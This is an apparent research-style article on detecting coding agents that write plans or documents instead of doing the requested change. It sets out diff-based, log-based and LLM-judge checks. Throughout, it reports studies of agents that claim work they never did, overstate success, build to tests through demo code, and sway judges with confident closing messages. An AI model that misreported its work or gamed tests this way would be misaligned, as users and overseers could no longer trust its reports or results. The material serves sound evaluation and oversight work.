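Notes can let a fresh agent restart a long task, and they can also define the work. In one of Anthropic's systems, a coding agent and an evaluating agent wrote down the criteria for finishing each stage of a project before it began. One stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program and sent the work back if it fell short.

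Anthropic used this system to build a program for making video games. A character in the resulting game could move, but nothing responded to the player in the version a single agent built. The system cost more than 20 times as much, and it added a planner and an evaluator as well as the written agreements, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the documents contributed. When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic dropped the separate stages and evaluated the work once at the end, since written notes that helped one model may only slow down the next.

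Notes lose information too. When Cognition relied on Sonnet 4.5's own notes instead of Devin's memory system, performance fell, partly because the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. In *CTXAgent* (2026), models replaced their own history with handoff summaries and one-line notes. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, OpenAI's Astra completed 71 of 80 steps this way and 76 with its full history. The score of Anthropic's Fable barely changed.

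One safeguard is to keep the original material after compaction. In the NVIDIA experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol went back to archived material after 19% of its compactions, so its summaries were not always enough. Anthropic's Managed Agents service stores the full record of events outside the context window and lets the model look up parts of it. An agent with such a record has less need to write its own history of the run.

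A rough calculation shows when a note is worth writing. Suppose a note takes `w` tokens to write and `r` tokens to read, and saves `s` tokens of repeated investigation if somebody needs it. If the chance that somebody needs it is `p`, the note saves tokens on average when:

`p × (s − r) > w`

If a note takes 800 tokens to write and 800 to read, and saves 6,000 when it is used (all invented figures), writing it saves tokens on average when the chance of use is above about 15%. A handoff file written before a planned reset is well above that threshold. A summary of a ten-minute fix is probably below it, because the user can read the patch. Records that nobody consults, like many of those in the AI Village, also fall below it.

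The calculation covers only token use. Notes begin to displace work when the agent keeps updating them without changing the deliverable, or when it treats a finished note as a reason to end the run. Near the limit of the context window, the problem can reinforce itself because each new summary leaves less room for the edit.

However, limiting how much an agent writes can make it perform worse. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but performance later fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

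## Detecting it from the files and the state left behind

An evaluator can usually tell whether an agent made the requested change by comparing the software before and after the run, without knowing why the agent stopped. A plan and a patch leave different files behind, and only the patch changes what the program does. The procedure below relies on this comparison, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, so its error rate is unknown. Most of the studies behind its parts concern related problems, such as inaccurate pull requests and faulty benchmarks.

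### The procedure

1. Before the run, write down the deliverable and an outcome check for it. The check should fail on the unchanged software and pass on a reference solution.
2. Save the state before the agent starts and again when the harness first returns control to the user.
3. Compare the two states and sort each changed file into executable code, configuration, tests, documentation, or plans and notes.
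4. Run the outcome check on the end state.
5. If the check fails and the agent changed only text, or changed nothing, flag the run as a candidate.
6. Discard the candidate if the deliverable was text, if the software needed no change, or if an obstacle blocked the agent.

A candidate that remains after step 6 is a case of substitution if the agent left a document or a closing message. If the agent left neither, it probably crashed.

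If the task is "add retries to the HTTP client", the evaluator could set up a test server that answers the first request with a temporary error and the second one normally. The check passes if a single call to the client results in two requests to the server and the client returns the normal answer. The check fails before the agent makes any changes, because the original client stops after one request. It will still fail if the agent only writes about retries, or adds a line that prints "Retrying..." without sending a second request.

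If a check already passes before the agent starts, the agent could pass it by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark accepted an empty response as a correct refusal.

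SWE-bench includes tests that the unchanged code fails, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls Fail-to-Pass tests. An agent that writes a plan and leaves the code alone will still pass all the other tests, so only the Fail-to-Pass tests can reveal that the change is missing.

The evaluator should write the check, because the agent's own tests may not run the real program. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of coding agents' test commits add mocks (stand-ins for parts of a program), compared with 26% of other test commits. A test with a mock client could pass even if the real client never retries.

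A check can also be too strict. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests expect a particular path. An agent could write a good script, save it elsewhere and fail. The procedure would not flag this run, because the agent left code, but it would wrongly record a failed attempt. If no agent passes a task in many tries, Anthropic first suspects a fault in the task.

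In a Git project, a plain `git diff` can miss some of the agent's changes. It leaves out files that Git isn't tracking yet, such as a new RETRY_PLAN.md, and shows nothing if the agent has already committed its work. It is safer to record the starting commit and compare it with everything in the folder at the end, including files that Git normally ignores.

An evaluator can apply the same steps to past sessions if somebody saved both states. They write the check afterwards and run it on the earlier state to confirm that it fails there.

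### Sorting the changed files

Simple rules about paths and file extensions can sort most files. The first four rows of this table follow Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, who compared pull requests by agents and humans. The last row was added to detect substitution.

| Type | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Tests | In a folder such as `tests/` or `spec/`, or with a name such as `test_client.py` |
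| Documentation | In a `docs/` folder, a README or changelog, or ending in `.md`, `.rst` or `.txt` |
| Configuration | In `.github/`, ending in `.yml`, `.toml` or `.ini`, or a known file such as `package.json` |
| Executable code | Everything else, unless the agent changed only comments or docstrings |
| Plans and notes | Text files whose name or headings mark them as a plan, to-do list, log or summary |

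The exception for comments and docstrings (descriptions written inside the code) is useful because an agent could put its whole retry plan in a comment at the top of `client.py`. This would look like a code change from the file extension, but the program would run exactly as before.

Dautovi and Wu list these rules among the possible sources of error in their results. A rule that treats every `.txt` file as documentation would misclassify `requirements.txt`, which lists the packages that Python's installer should install for a program. The order of the rules can also cause errors, because an evaluator that looks for test folders first would count a plan saved as `tests/RETRY_PLAN.md` as a test and fail to flag the run.

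File-sorting rules designed for another purpose can also misclassify an agent's work. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), for example, groups source code from folders such as `scripts/` with documentation, because its subject is the main application. If a user asked for a script, an evaluator using that rule could mistake the finished script for documentation.

Telling plans apart from other documentation is harder, but the distinction doesn't affect the flag, since both are text. It only helps the evaluator report which one the agent wrote instead of doing the task. Configuration counts as an attempt because in some clients changing one setting turns retries on. If an agent adds only a test for retries, it has started the work, so step 5 doesn't flag the run, but somebody should read it.

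To decide whether the deliverable was text, an evaluator should use the user's request rather than the pull request's label, which is a poor guide. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,478 agent pull requests that a public dataset classes as documentation work. Only 48.7% changed documentation files alone, and 29.0% changed none. The study made no exception for comments when it classified files, so some of the 29.0% may have been docstring edits.

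### The five runs

This table applies the procedure to the five runs from the opening example, in which a user asks for retries.

| Run | Changed files | Outcome check | Candidate? | Result after step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Code | Passes | No | Work done |
| B | A plan | Fails | Yes | Substitution |
| C | None | Fails | Yes | Substitution; the code is only in the final message |
| D | Code and documentation | Passes | No | Work done, plus an unrequested document |
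| E | None | Fails | Yes | Discarded, because the harness gave read access only |

A bug in run A would make the check fail, but the changed code would keep the run from becoming a candidate.

Runs C and E leave identical files, so the evaluator needs the harness's configuration to tell them apart. Other obstacles, such as an outage in an outside service, appear only during the run. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a benchmark detect such outages and stop the evaluation, which keeps the affected runs out of the results.

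Recording how each run ended also helps. In the obstacle experiment by Chen and colleagues, the harness stopped a run after 80 steps or after three replies in a row without a tool call. They scored both endings as failures where the agent could have recovered. That suited their question, but an evaluator looking for substitution should keep the two separate, because an agent that reaches the step limit may have been working until the end, whereas substitution in that harness would look like three replies without a tool call.

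Step 1 should exclude most tasks that need no change, because a check for existing behaviour passes before the agent starts. The FixedBench benchmark tests agents on such tasks.

### Why the share of documentation misleads

Flagging every run in which most of the changed lines are documentation can flag agents that did the task and miss agents that didn't. Suppose the agent in run D fixed the client with 5 lines of code and then wrote a 200-line summary. Documentation makes up 98% of the changed lines (200 of 205), but the client now retries. If another agent added only an empty function called `retry_request`, the documentation share would be 0%, and the client would still give up after one request.

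A threshold of 95% would therefore flag the finished task and miss the unfinished one. It would flag run B, where the share is 100%, but not run C, where the share is undefined because no lines changed. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the number of lines has no fixed relation to whether the program does what the user asked.

Among runs that pass the outcome check, a high share is still a useful sign that the agent made a small fix and added a lot of unrequested documentation.

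### Code that only describes the work

Step 5 doesn't account for empty functions like `retry_request`. The file rules treat it as executable code because it is in a code file and isn't a comment, but it implements nothing, just like a plan. The evaluator therefore needs to look inside the changed functions when the check fails.

Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, provide a way to do this. They sorted functions by their contents, after removing comments:

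- **Empty:** the function has no statements.
- **Output or trivial only:** it prints something, returns a constant or only declares variables.
- **Placeholder:** it contains wording such as "TODO" or "in a real implementation".
- **Minimal:** it has a few statements, with no branches or loops.
- **Logic:** it has branches or loops, or at least three statements that do something.

Mahmud and colleagues call empty, trivial and placeholder functions stubs. If every function an agent changed is a stub and the check fails, it makes sense to treat the change as text and flag the run.

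This test should come after the outcome check, because real fixes can look trivial. Changing `MAX_RETRIES = 0` to `MAX_RETRIES = 3` alters only a constant, but it could be the entire fix.

In the experiment, four models wrote C++ functions from public requirements documents, and more than a quarter of the functions were stubs. The models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so this rate is weak evidence about today's leading agents. The models also had to explain their reasoning before writing each function. When the reasoning mentioned a safety check, such as testing for empty input, the function contained no recognisable check at least half the time. The researchers looked for checks by matching patterns in the code, so they may have missed some.

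### Text that runs, and work outside the repository

Some text files change what software does. For example, coding agents act on what they read in AGENTS.md, a Markdown file. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) quotes a change to this file in the rsyslog project with the message "Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh". If a user asks for that change, editing the Markdown file is the whole task. Giving an agent a small task in the repository would show whether it still calls the script. Edits to prompts that a program loads from Markdown, or to README files whose examples double as tests, also need to be checked by running the software that uses them.

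The file rules would classify all of these edits as documentation, but the procedure flags a run only when the check fails, and a good check would pass here.

A deployment creates the opposite difficulty, because an agent can do the work without changing a file in the repository. Suppose a user asks an agent to put version 2.4 of a service on the test server. The check should query the running service for its version number. If it returns 2.4, the agent did the job.

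If the agent instead writes a file called `deploy.sh` and stops, the repository contains new executable code, but the service still runs the old version. Step 5 would not flag this run, although the script amounts to instructions for the user. For work outside the repository, a new script should count as an attempt only if the agent ran it, which the evaluator can confirm in the action log.

Other work on outside systems needs similar checks. Anthropic describes how WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, looks in a shop's own records to confirm that an agent placed an order, because a confirmation page alone could mislead. Zhu and colleagues advise that such a check accept every state that a correct agent could produce. It should also examine parts of the system unrelated to the task, in case the agent changed them.

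### READMEs that claim too much

The procedure flags any run that changes only text, such as one where the agent writes a README section about retries and touches nothing else. Runs that change both text and code are harder to catch. An agent might build two of three requested features and describe all three in the README. Because the code did change, the procedure misses the unbuilt feature unless the evaluator has written a separate check for each feature.

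Comparing the wording of the description with the changed files takes less effort but is unreliable. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 agent pull requests on how well the description matched the code and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%. When they compared the scores with hand-assigned labels, about a quarter of the flags were wrong, and the scoring missed 45% of the real mismatches.

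The researchers also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. These are false reports, and they are also cases of substitution only when the missing change was the deliverable. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". An empty diff and a phrase like this would also fit an agent that announced its work and stopped.

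A README can also mislead readers about a program that does exist. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* examines an LLM-written imitation of the database SQLite. The program compiles and passes its tests, and its README describes it as a drop-in replacement for part of SQLite. In the blogger's own benchmark on 100 rows, looking up rows by primary key took 20,171 times as long as in SQLite. The program contains a fast search function but doesn't use it for ordinary lookups. This is a single benchmark, and it concerns bad engineering rather than substitution, but neither the README nor the tests revealed the problem.

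### A detector that missed real code

An evaluator can also miss work that an agent has done. In the blog post *Field Notes from the AI Frontier*, the operator of a social network for AI agents describes asking 99 agents to write one Python file connecting eight existing parts of a Mars simulation. The agents produced 134 discussions, one with 84 comments, but the operator's script for copying code from posts into the project extracted none.

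Five agents had posted working Python, but the harvester counted zero code blocks because it recognised only those labelled with a file name, as in `python:src/filename.py`, and the five had labelled theirs `python`. The count therefore didn't measure how many agents had written code, although it looks like widespread substitution.

The operator had given the agents the exact format, so the five did break an instruction. But the agents delivered code in their posts, as agents in Ark do in the final message, so a wrong label is a failed delivery rather than substitution. The many agents who only debated the design are a better match for substitution, although it isn't clear from the post that each of them was supposed to write the file.

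The operator's other monitoring tools also made mistakes. One counted votes left over from an earlier task and marked a new task as settled before anyone had discussed it. Saving the state at the start of each task prevents that kind of error, because the evaluator can exclude whatever was already there.

The account is entirely self-reported, and its totals conflict. The operator claims 17,955 comments in a single day, then says comment volume rose to 2,042 over three days. The post shows how a detector can fail, but it does not measure how often agents talk instead of coding. An evaluator who gets a count of zero should read a sample of the raw output before trusting the count.

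### What a passing check can miss

Tests cover only part of what makes a change acceptable. The clearest measurement comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written contributions without telling them whether an AI or a person had written each one. For the main comparison, it used only contributions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests and counted the rest as rejected.

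Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. Without it, the gap was about 35 points.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The conditions were somewhat artificial because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks and the agents couldn't respond to feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current agents.

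These results limit what an evaluator can conclude from "work done" in the table of five runs, but they don't weaken the candidate flag. A patch that passes SWE-bench's tests has changed the program, so the rejected patches were flawed attempts at the task rather than documentation or plans written in its place. If a check passes when the agent has changed only text, the check is probably faulty, unless the program reads that text.

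METR also removed leftover debugging files by hand before the review, because nobody had told the agents to delete them. An evaluator who wants to detect unrequested documents, as in run D, should leave every file in place.

Agents can pass a good set of tests without producing what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent rebuild a data table as a reusable library, with a demo program to show it working. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests against the demo without seeing how the tests worked. Eleven of those runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the agent had put some or all of the tested behaviour directly in the demo and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. One agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, but its closing message listed the library's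 parts as finished.

These agents wrote plenty of working code, so they had not replaced the task with text. But a user who wanted a library didn't get one, and the test score didn't reveal this. The researchers found the unused code by examining the finished source code. They confirmed the result by replacing library functions with ones that do nothing and running the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, which meant the demo didn't depend on the library's resizing code. In a run where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

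An evaluator can do the same with the HTTP client by disabling the new retry function and repeating the check. If the server still receives two requests, the retries come from somewhere else, perhaps a demo that the rest of the program never uses.

Even a perfect check and a complete file comparison can't show what the agent tried along the way. An agent that edited the client, broke it and restored the original leaves the same files as one that never opened it, so telling them apart requires the action log.

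## Detecting it from the action log and the agent's report

The action log shows edits that the agent later undid and whether the agent ran the tests it mentions in its report. An evaluator can use the log to tell a failed attempt from substitution and to check the agent's claims. Most research on such checks concerns how accurately agents report their work, and nobody appears to have published a test of a log-based detector for substitution.

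### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

An evaluator can line up what the agent planned, did and reported in five steps:

1. Split the plan into intended actions, the log into tool calls and the report into separate claims.
2. Label each item with a type of action and a target, such as "edit, `client.py`".
3. Match each planned action and each claim to a tool call of the same type with the same target.
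4. Check that the call succeeded and came at the right time. A test run before the last edit does not show that the final code passes.
5. Look for the action that would produce the deliverable. If the log has no such action, the run is a candidate for substitution, whatever the agent planned or reported.

The timing check in step 4 catches a problem seen in *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents build other agents. Six final reports on the new agents contained claims that the record did not support. In four of them, the agent claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, but the final version had never run.

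The table shows how each form of substitution appears in the action log and the agent's report when a user asks the agent to add retries to the HTTP client. The last row shows a failed attempt for comparison.

| Form | Stated plan | Action log | Work report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan file | An edit to the client | Reads, then a write to a plan file | A pointer to the plan, often with a question about proceeding |
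| Announced next step | An edit to the client | Reads, and no edit | "I'll now add the retry logic" |
| Documentation | An edit to the client | A write to the README only | A description of retries as a working feature |
| Instructions or code in the chat | Often none | Reads, and no writes | Steps or code for the user to apply |
| Reported work that never happened | An edit to the client | No edit | "I added retries and the tests pass" |
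| Failed attempt | An edit to the client | An edit, a failing test and a restored file | An account of the failure |

In every substitution row, the log has no edit to the client. The evaluator also has to look for edits made through shell commands and, if the agent delegated the edit, check the sub-agent's log.

### Three measures of the gaps

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these records across 5,851 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, with 355,942 tool calls. They reduced every planned action, tool call and claim to one of six types:

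- READ: inspecting files or searching
- WRITE: creating or editing files
- EXECUTE: running commands, tests or builds
- NETWORK: fetching something from another computer
- ORCHESTRATE: managing task lists and sub-agents
- OTHER: anything else

Each session then becomes three sequences of types: P for the plan, L for the log and R for the report. The researchers calculated three measures from them:

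`Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|`

`Omission = 1 − (tool calls that a claim refers to) / |L|`

`Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|`

|P| is the number of items in P, and LCS is the length of the longest series of types that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order and 1 if it carried out none. Omission is the share of tool calls missing from the report. Repair ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if the report resembles the plan more than the log.

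Suppose an agent plans to read `client.py`, edit it and run the tests (READ, WRITE, EXECUTE). It reads `client.py`, the tests and a settings file, and then writes `RETRY_PLAN.md` (READ, READ, READ, WRITE). It then reports, "I updated `client.py` and ran the tests" (WRITE, EXECUTE).

The plan and the log share the series READ, WRITE, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Both items in the report appear in the plan, but only WRITE appears in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. For omission, the researchers' rules match a claim that names a file to the first tool call on that file. The claim about updating `client.py` therefore matches the call that only read it, and omission is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

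These scores understate the problem, because WRITE covers both code and documents and the plan file passes for the planned edit. An evaluator who is looking for substitution should count writing code and writing text as separate types, and match a claim only to a call of the same type:

| Measure | Original six types | Code and text separated |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Omission | 0.75 | 1.00 |
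| Repair | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The original method would also miss an agent that announces its next step and then stops. The method treats the last message of a session as the report and checks it only for claims about finished work. A message like "I'll now add the retry logic" makes no such claim, so an evaluator should also check the last message for promises.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

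On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's tool calls. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. These lists scored an average of 0.20 against the logs, where 1 is a perfect match, so a reader who sees only the report learns little about how the agent worked.

Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. Only 38.7% of sessions had a positive repair score, meaning that the report resembled the plan more than the log, and the median score was zero. But repair scores were higher when agents diverged further from their plans. In the researchers' regression, a session with complete divergence scored about 0.77 higher than a session with none.

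This result follows partly from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any series that the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log, and repair cannot be positive. The formulas don't require repair to be positive when divergence is high, so the drift is probably real, but 0.77 probably exaggerates it.

The drift resembles what happens when an agent plans an edit, writes a document instead and then reports making the edit. But the measure compares types of action and ignores their targets, so an evaluator can use a positive score only to choose which reports to read. The researchers could calculate it for only 2,327 of the 5,851 sessions, because the others lacked a plan, a log or a report that could be compared.

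Divergence from the plan is a poor warning sign, because it had no relation to whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified with a plan in their prompt, and they kept to the plan's declared order in only 12% to 25% of runs. DeepSeek-V4 kept to the order in 25.4% of runs but solved 36.0% of the issues, so it must have solved some of them without following it.

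Departing from a plan can also be the right decision. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 coding trajectories and found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. To detect substitution, the evaluator needs to know whether the agent skipped the step that would have produced the deliverable, which an overall divergence score does not show.

### Why leaving things out is normal

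High omission does not prove deception or substitution, because a short report of a long session must leave almost everything out. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match at most one call, so four accurate claims would still omit at least 93% of the 59 calls. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured a median omission of 94.9%, barely above this minimum.

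Scoring runs by omission can even rank an agent that did the task below one that only wrote a plan. Suppose one agent makes 40 tool calls, adds working retries, and reports the edit and the passing tests. Its report omits 38 of the 40 calls, or 95%. Another agent reads three files, writes RETRY_PLAN.md and accurately reports the plan. Its report omits three of four calls, or 75%.

A helpful summary should also leave out thirty file reads. To show deception, an evaluator would need evidence that the agent made a false claim or concealed an important fact, and some reason to think that it meant to mislead.

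The paper is inconsistent about whether omission is related to later problems. According to its abstract, omission did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction. In the results, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. The difference is statistically significant but too small to help an evaluator sort runs.

### A judge that accepted unsupported claims

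Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also wanted to count the claims that had no support in the log. Simple rules settled 45.2% of the claims, and an LLM judge decided most of the rest. To check the judge, they labelled 99 claims themselves without looking at its verdicts. Most of the judge's errors favoured the agent.

| Hand label | Judge accepted the claim | Judge rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (36 claims) | 29 | 7 |
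| Unsupported (63 claims) | 37 | 26 |

The judge accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims, or 59%. Its Cohen's kappa was only 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. The hand labels do not give an overall rate either, because the researchers chose the 99 claims to cover each kind of verdict.

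Some of the unsupported claims look plausible next to the log. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its only commands searched the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, but its commands only inspected existing test runs and files. A judge has to find the command that would have produced the claimed result, because checking only for related activity would lead it to accept both claims.

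### False claims in ordinary reports

Yang and colleagues studied false and unsupported claims in more detail. They began with 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. This left 395 claims. The records were clear enough to classify 339 of them into four categories with eleven subtypes:

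| Category | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Incomplete work presented as complete (110); behaviour that fails under a promised condition (71); a partial result treated as proof that something works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong quantities (11); wrong history of actions (13); wrong results of checks (21) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported causes (25); incorrect technical rules (17) |
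| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong source (3); wrong object (13); wrong version (12) |

Some claims have more than one label, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. These figures cover only problems that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Overstated success may be so common here partly because users easily notice when a feature doesn't work.

If an agent wrote only a plan and reported finished code, the claim would probably count as incomplete work or a wrong history of actions. In most of the published examples, however, the agent had done real work. In one session, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to a different repository from the one the pull request used, so the requested change never reached the pull request. The delivery failed and the report was false, but the agent had not substituted writing for the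 task.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports, whether or not a user had complained, to estimate how common such claims are. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. Unfaithful claims include those that go further than the evidence as well as false ones. They don't offer the figure as a rate for the whole of SWE-chat, because they could not settle every claim and may have missed some.

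They then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and check each one against the earlier conversation and log. Their categories guide the checks, and the detector must return excerpts and reasons. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

Both methods are scored by macro-F1. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that it finds. F1 combines them as `2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones, so the rarer kind counts as much as the other. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

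| Result on 2,356 claims | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector's lead of about 13 points is substantial, but it missed 63 unfaithful claims. Some of its false alarms occurred because it was too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that installing a package had created a file because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, even though the command normally creates it.

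The test also has limits. The score covers only claims on the researchers' list, so an alarm about any other sentence apparently did not count as a mistake. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors the detector makes. The baseline differed from the detector in several ways, so we can't attribute the detector's lead to the categories alone. All the sessions came from public repositories, so the detector may perform differently on private company code.

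### Honest reports of undone work

Even a perfect FaithDetector would miss many substitutions, because an agent can report truthfully on what it did without having done the requested task. If an agent asked to add retries writes only RETRY_PLAN.md and reports "I wrote a plan for adding retries", the log confirms the claim even though the agent added no retries.

The repair measure would also make this run look good. With code and text separated, the report contains one item, writing text. That item appears in the log but not in the agent's plan to edit the client, so repair is 0/1 − 1/1 = −1, the score when every reported item is in the log and none is in the plan.

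An agent's admission that it did not finish the task is still useful to an evaluator, because agents seldom have a reason to deny completed work. In *AgentSWE*, agents admitted partial completion or failure in 21 reports, none of which conflicted with the record. All nine unsupported reports were claims of completion. The sample is small, but it suggests that an evaluator can usually believe an agent that admits it only wrote a plan. But the evaluator needs to check the agent's stated reason, since an agent that blames missing write access may never have tried to edit the file.

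### What misled the judges

An LLM judge could in principle check both the work and the report, but confident wording can mislead it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the end state shows otherwise. The study covers the benchmarks tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and AppWorld, in which coding agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps, such as payments and music.

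In tau2-bench, 616 of 1,730 failed runs (35.6%) were false successes. The share was almost half for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also check the system. In AppWorld, agents recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). This figure covers only agent designs that sometimes recorded failure, and the models were old, such as GPT-4o.

Neither figure measures substitution, and Advani's labels exclude two forms of it. In tau2-bench, a closing message such as "shall I proceed?" counts as an honest failure. In AppWorld, Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording any status. Runs in which the agent announced its next step and then stopped would be in this group.

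Advani then had five LLM judges assess whether the tau2-bench agents had completed their tasks. The judges were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's closing message. With the closing message it scored 0.576, and adding a checklist of five criteria did not change the score. Adding the full task specification raised it only to 0.632.

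Confident language was the main surface signal that misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges gave runs with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs in which the agent admitted failure. The judges therefore penalized agents more for admitting failure than for falsely claiming success.

Advani concludes that the judges in AppWorld took long, complex series of calls as a sign of completion, even if the agent had only read data. The best score there was 0.54, but this is weak evidence against the judges because all 200 test runs had failed. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half, so a judge that correctly marked every run as incomplete would also have scored about 0.5.

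Simple classifiers did better than the judges. One that counted words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tau2-bench, and a similar one that counted calls scored 0.95 on AppWorld. On AppWorld, a series of reads followed by a claim of completion was a strong sign of false success, and an agent that reports an edit it never made would leave much the same pattern. But these classifiers do worse outside the setting they were trained on. One trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only about 0.67 to 0.70.

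Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the tau2-bench classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision and recall imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with almost half in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only about a fifth of the false successes in its test by flagging 10% of the runs.

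The judges in this study are also dated, and most of the prompts allowed them only a verdict and a confidence score. They did not have to cite evidence, and they never saw the final database. Judges have done better on narrower questions. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a judge to look for specific violations of procedure in an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. People checked 150 of the judge's assessments and confirmed 89.3%.

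*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier's design can matter more than the choice of model. The paper's verifier writes its criteria before it receives the run, looks for evidence on each one, and gives screenshots priority over the agent's claims. On two sets of web tasks, it accepted 1% and 8% of the runs that people had marked as failures, while an older judge, WebVoyager, accepted 45% and 60%. Giving WebVoyager the newer model that the paper's verifier uses lowered its rates to 10% and 28%, but on one set this raised the share of real successes it rejected from 24% to 44%.

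The new verifier is also strict, and it rejected almost a third of the real successes. A substitution detector that made the same kind of error would flag agents for avoiding work they had done.

### Instructions for a judge

An evaluator can turn these findings into a procedure for an LLM judge. Nobody appears to have tested this exact procedure on substitution, so it needs its own validation.

1. Write down the deliverable before the judge sees the run. Rosset and colleagues found that a model that writes and applies its criteria in one step fits them to what the agent did. Such a judge might decide that a good plan was the goal.
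2. Give the judge the request, the standing instructions and mode, the full action log, and the end state, including the changed files and the result of the outcome check. Hold back the agent's report for now.
3. Ask narrow questions. Did the user ask for the work to be carried out? Which tool call made the requested change? Is the change in the end state? If not, what did the agent produce, and did anything in the log prevent the change?
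4. Require an exact quotation from the log or the changed files for each answer, and allow "not enough evidence" as an answer. A program can confirm that each quotation is genuine.
5. Show the judge the report, and have it check each claim against the log. Record this result separately from the verdict on the work.

The agent's own words should count as evidence of completion only if the user asked for those words. *Skill Coverage* (2026) has a similar rule for judging whether agents follow instructions. Under that rule, a final response that merely claims compliance is not enough unless the instruction was about the response itself.

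Quotations help people check a verdict, but they don't guarantee that it's correct. Tang and colleagues discarded almost half of the episodes in their second pass, and those episodes also had quotations.

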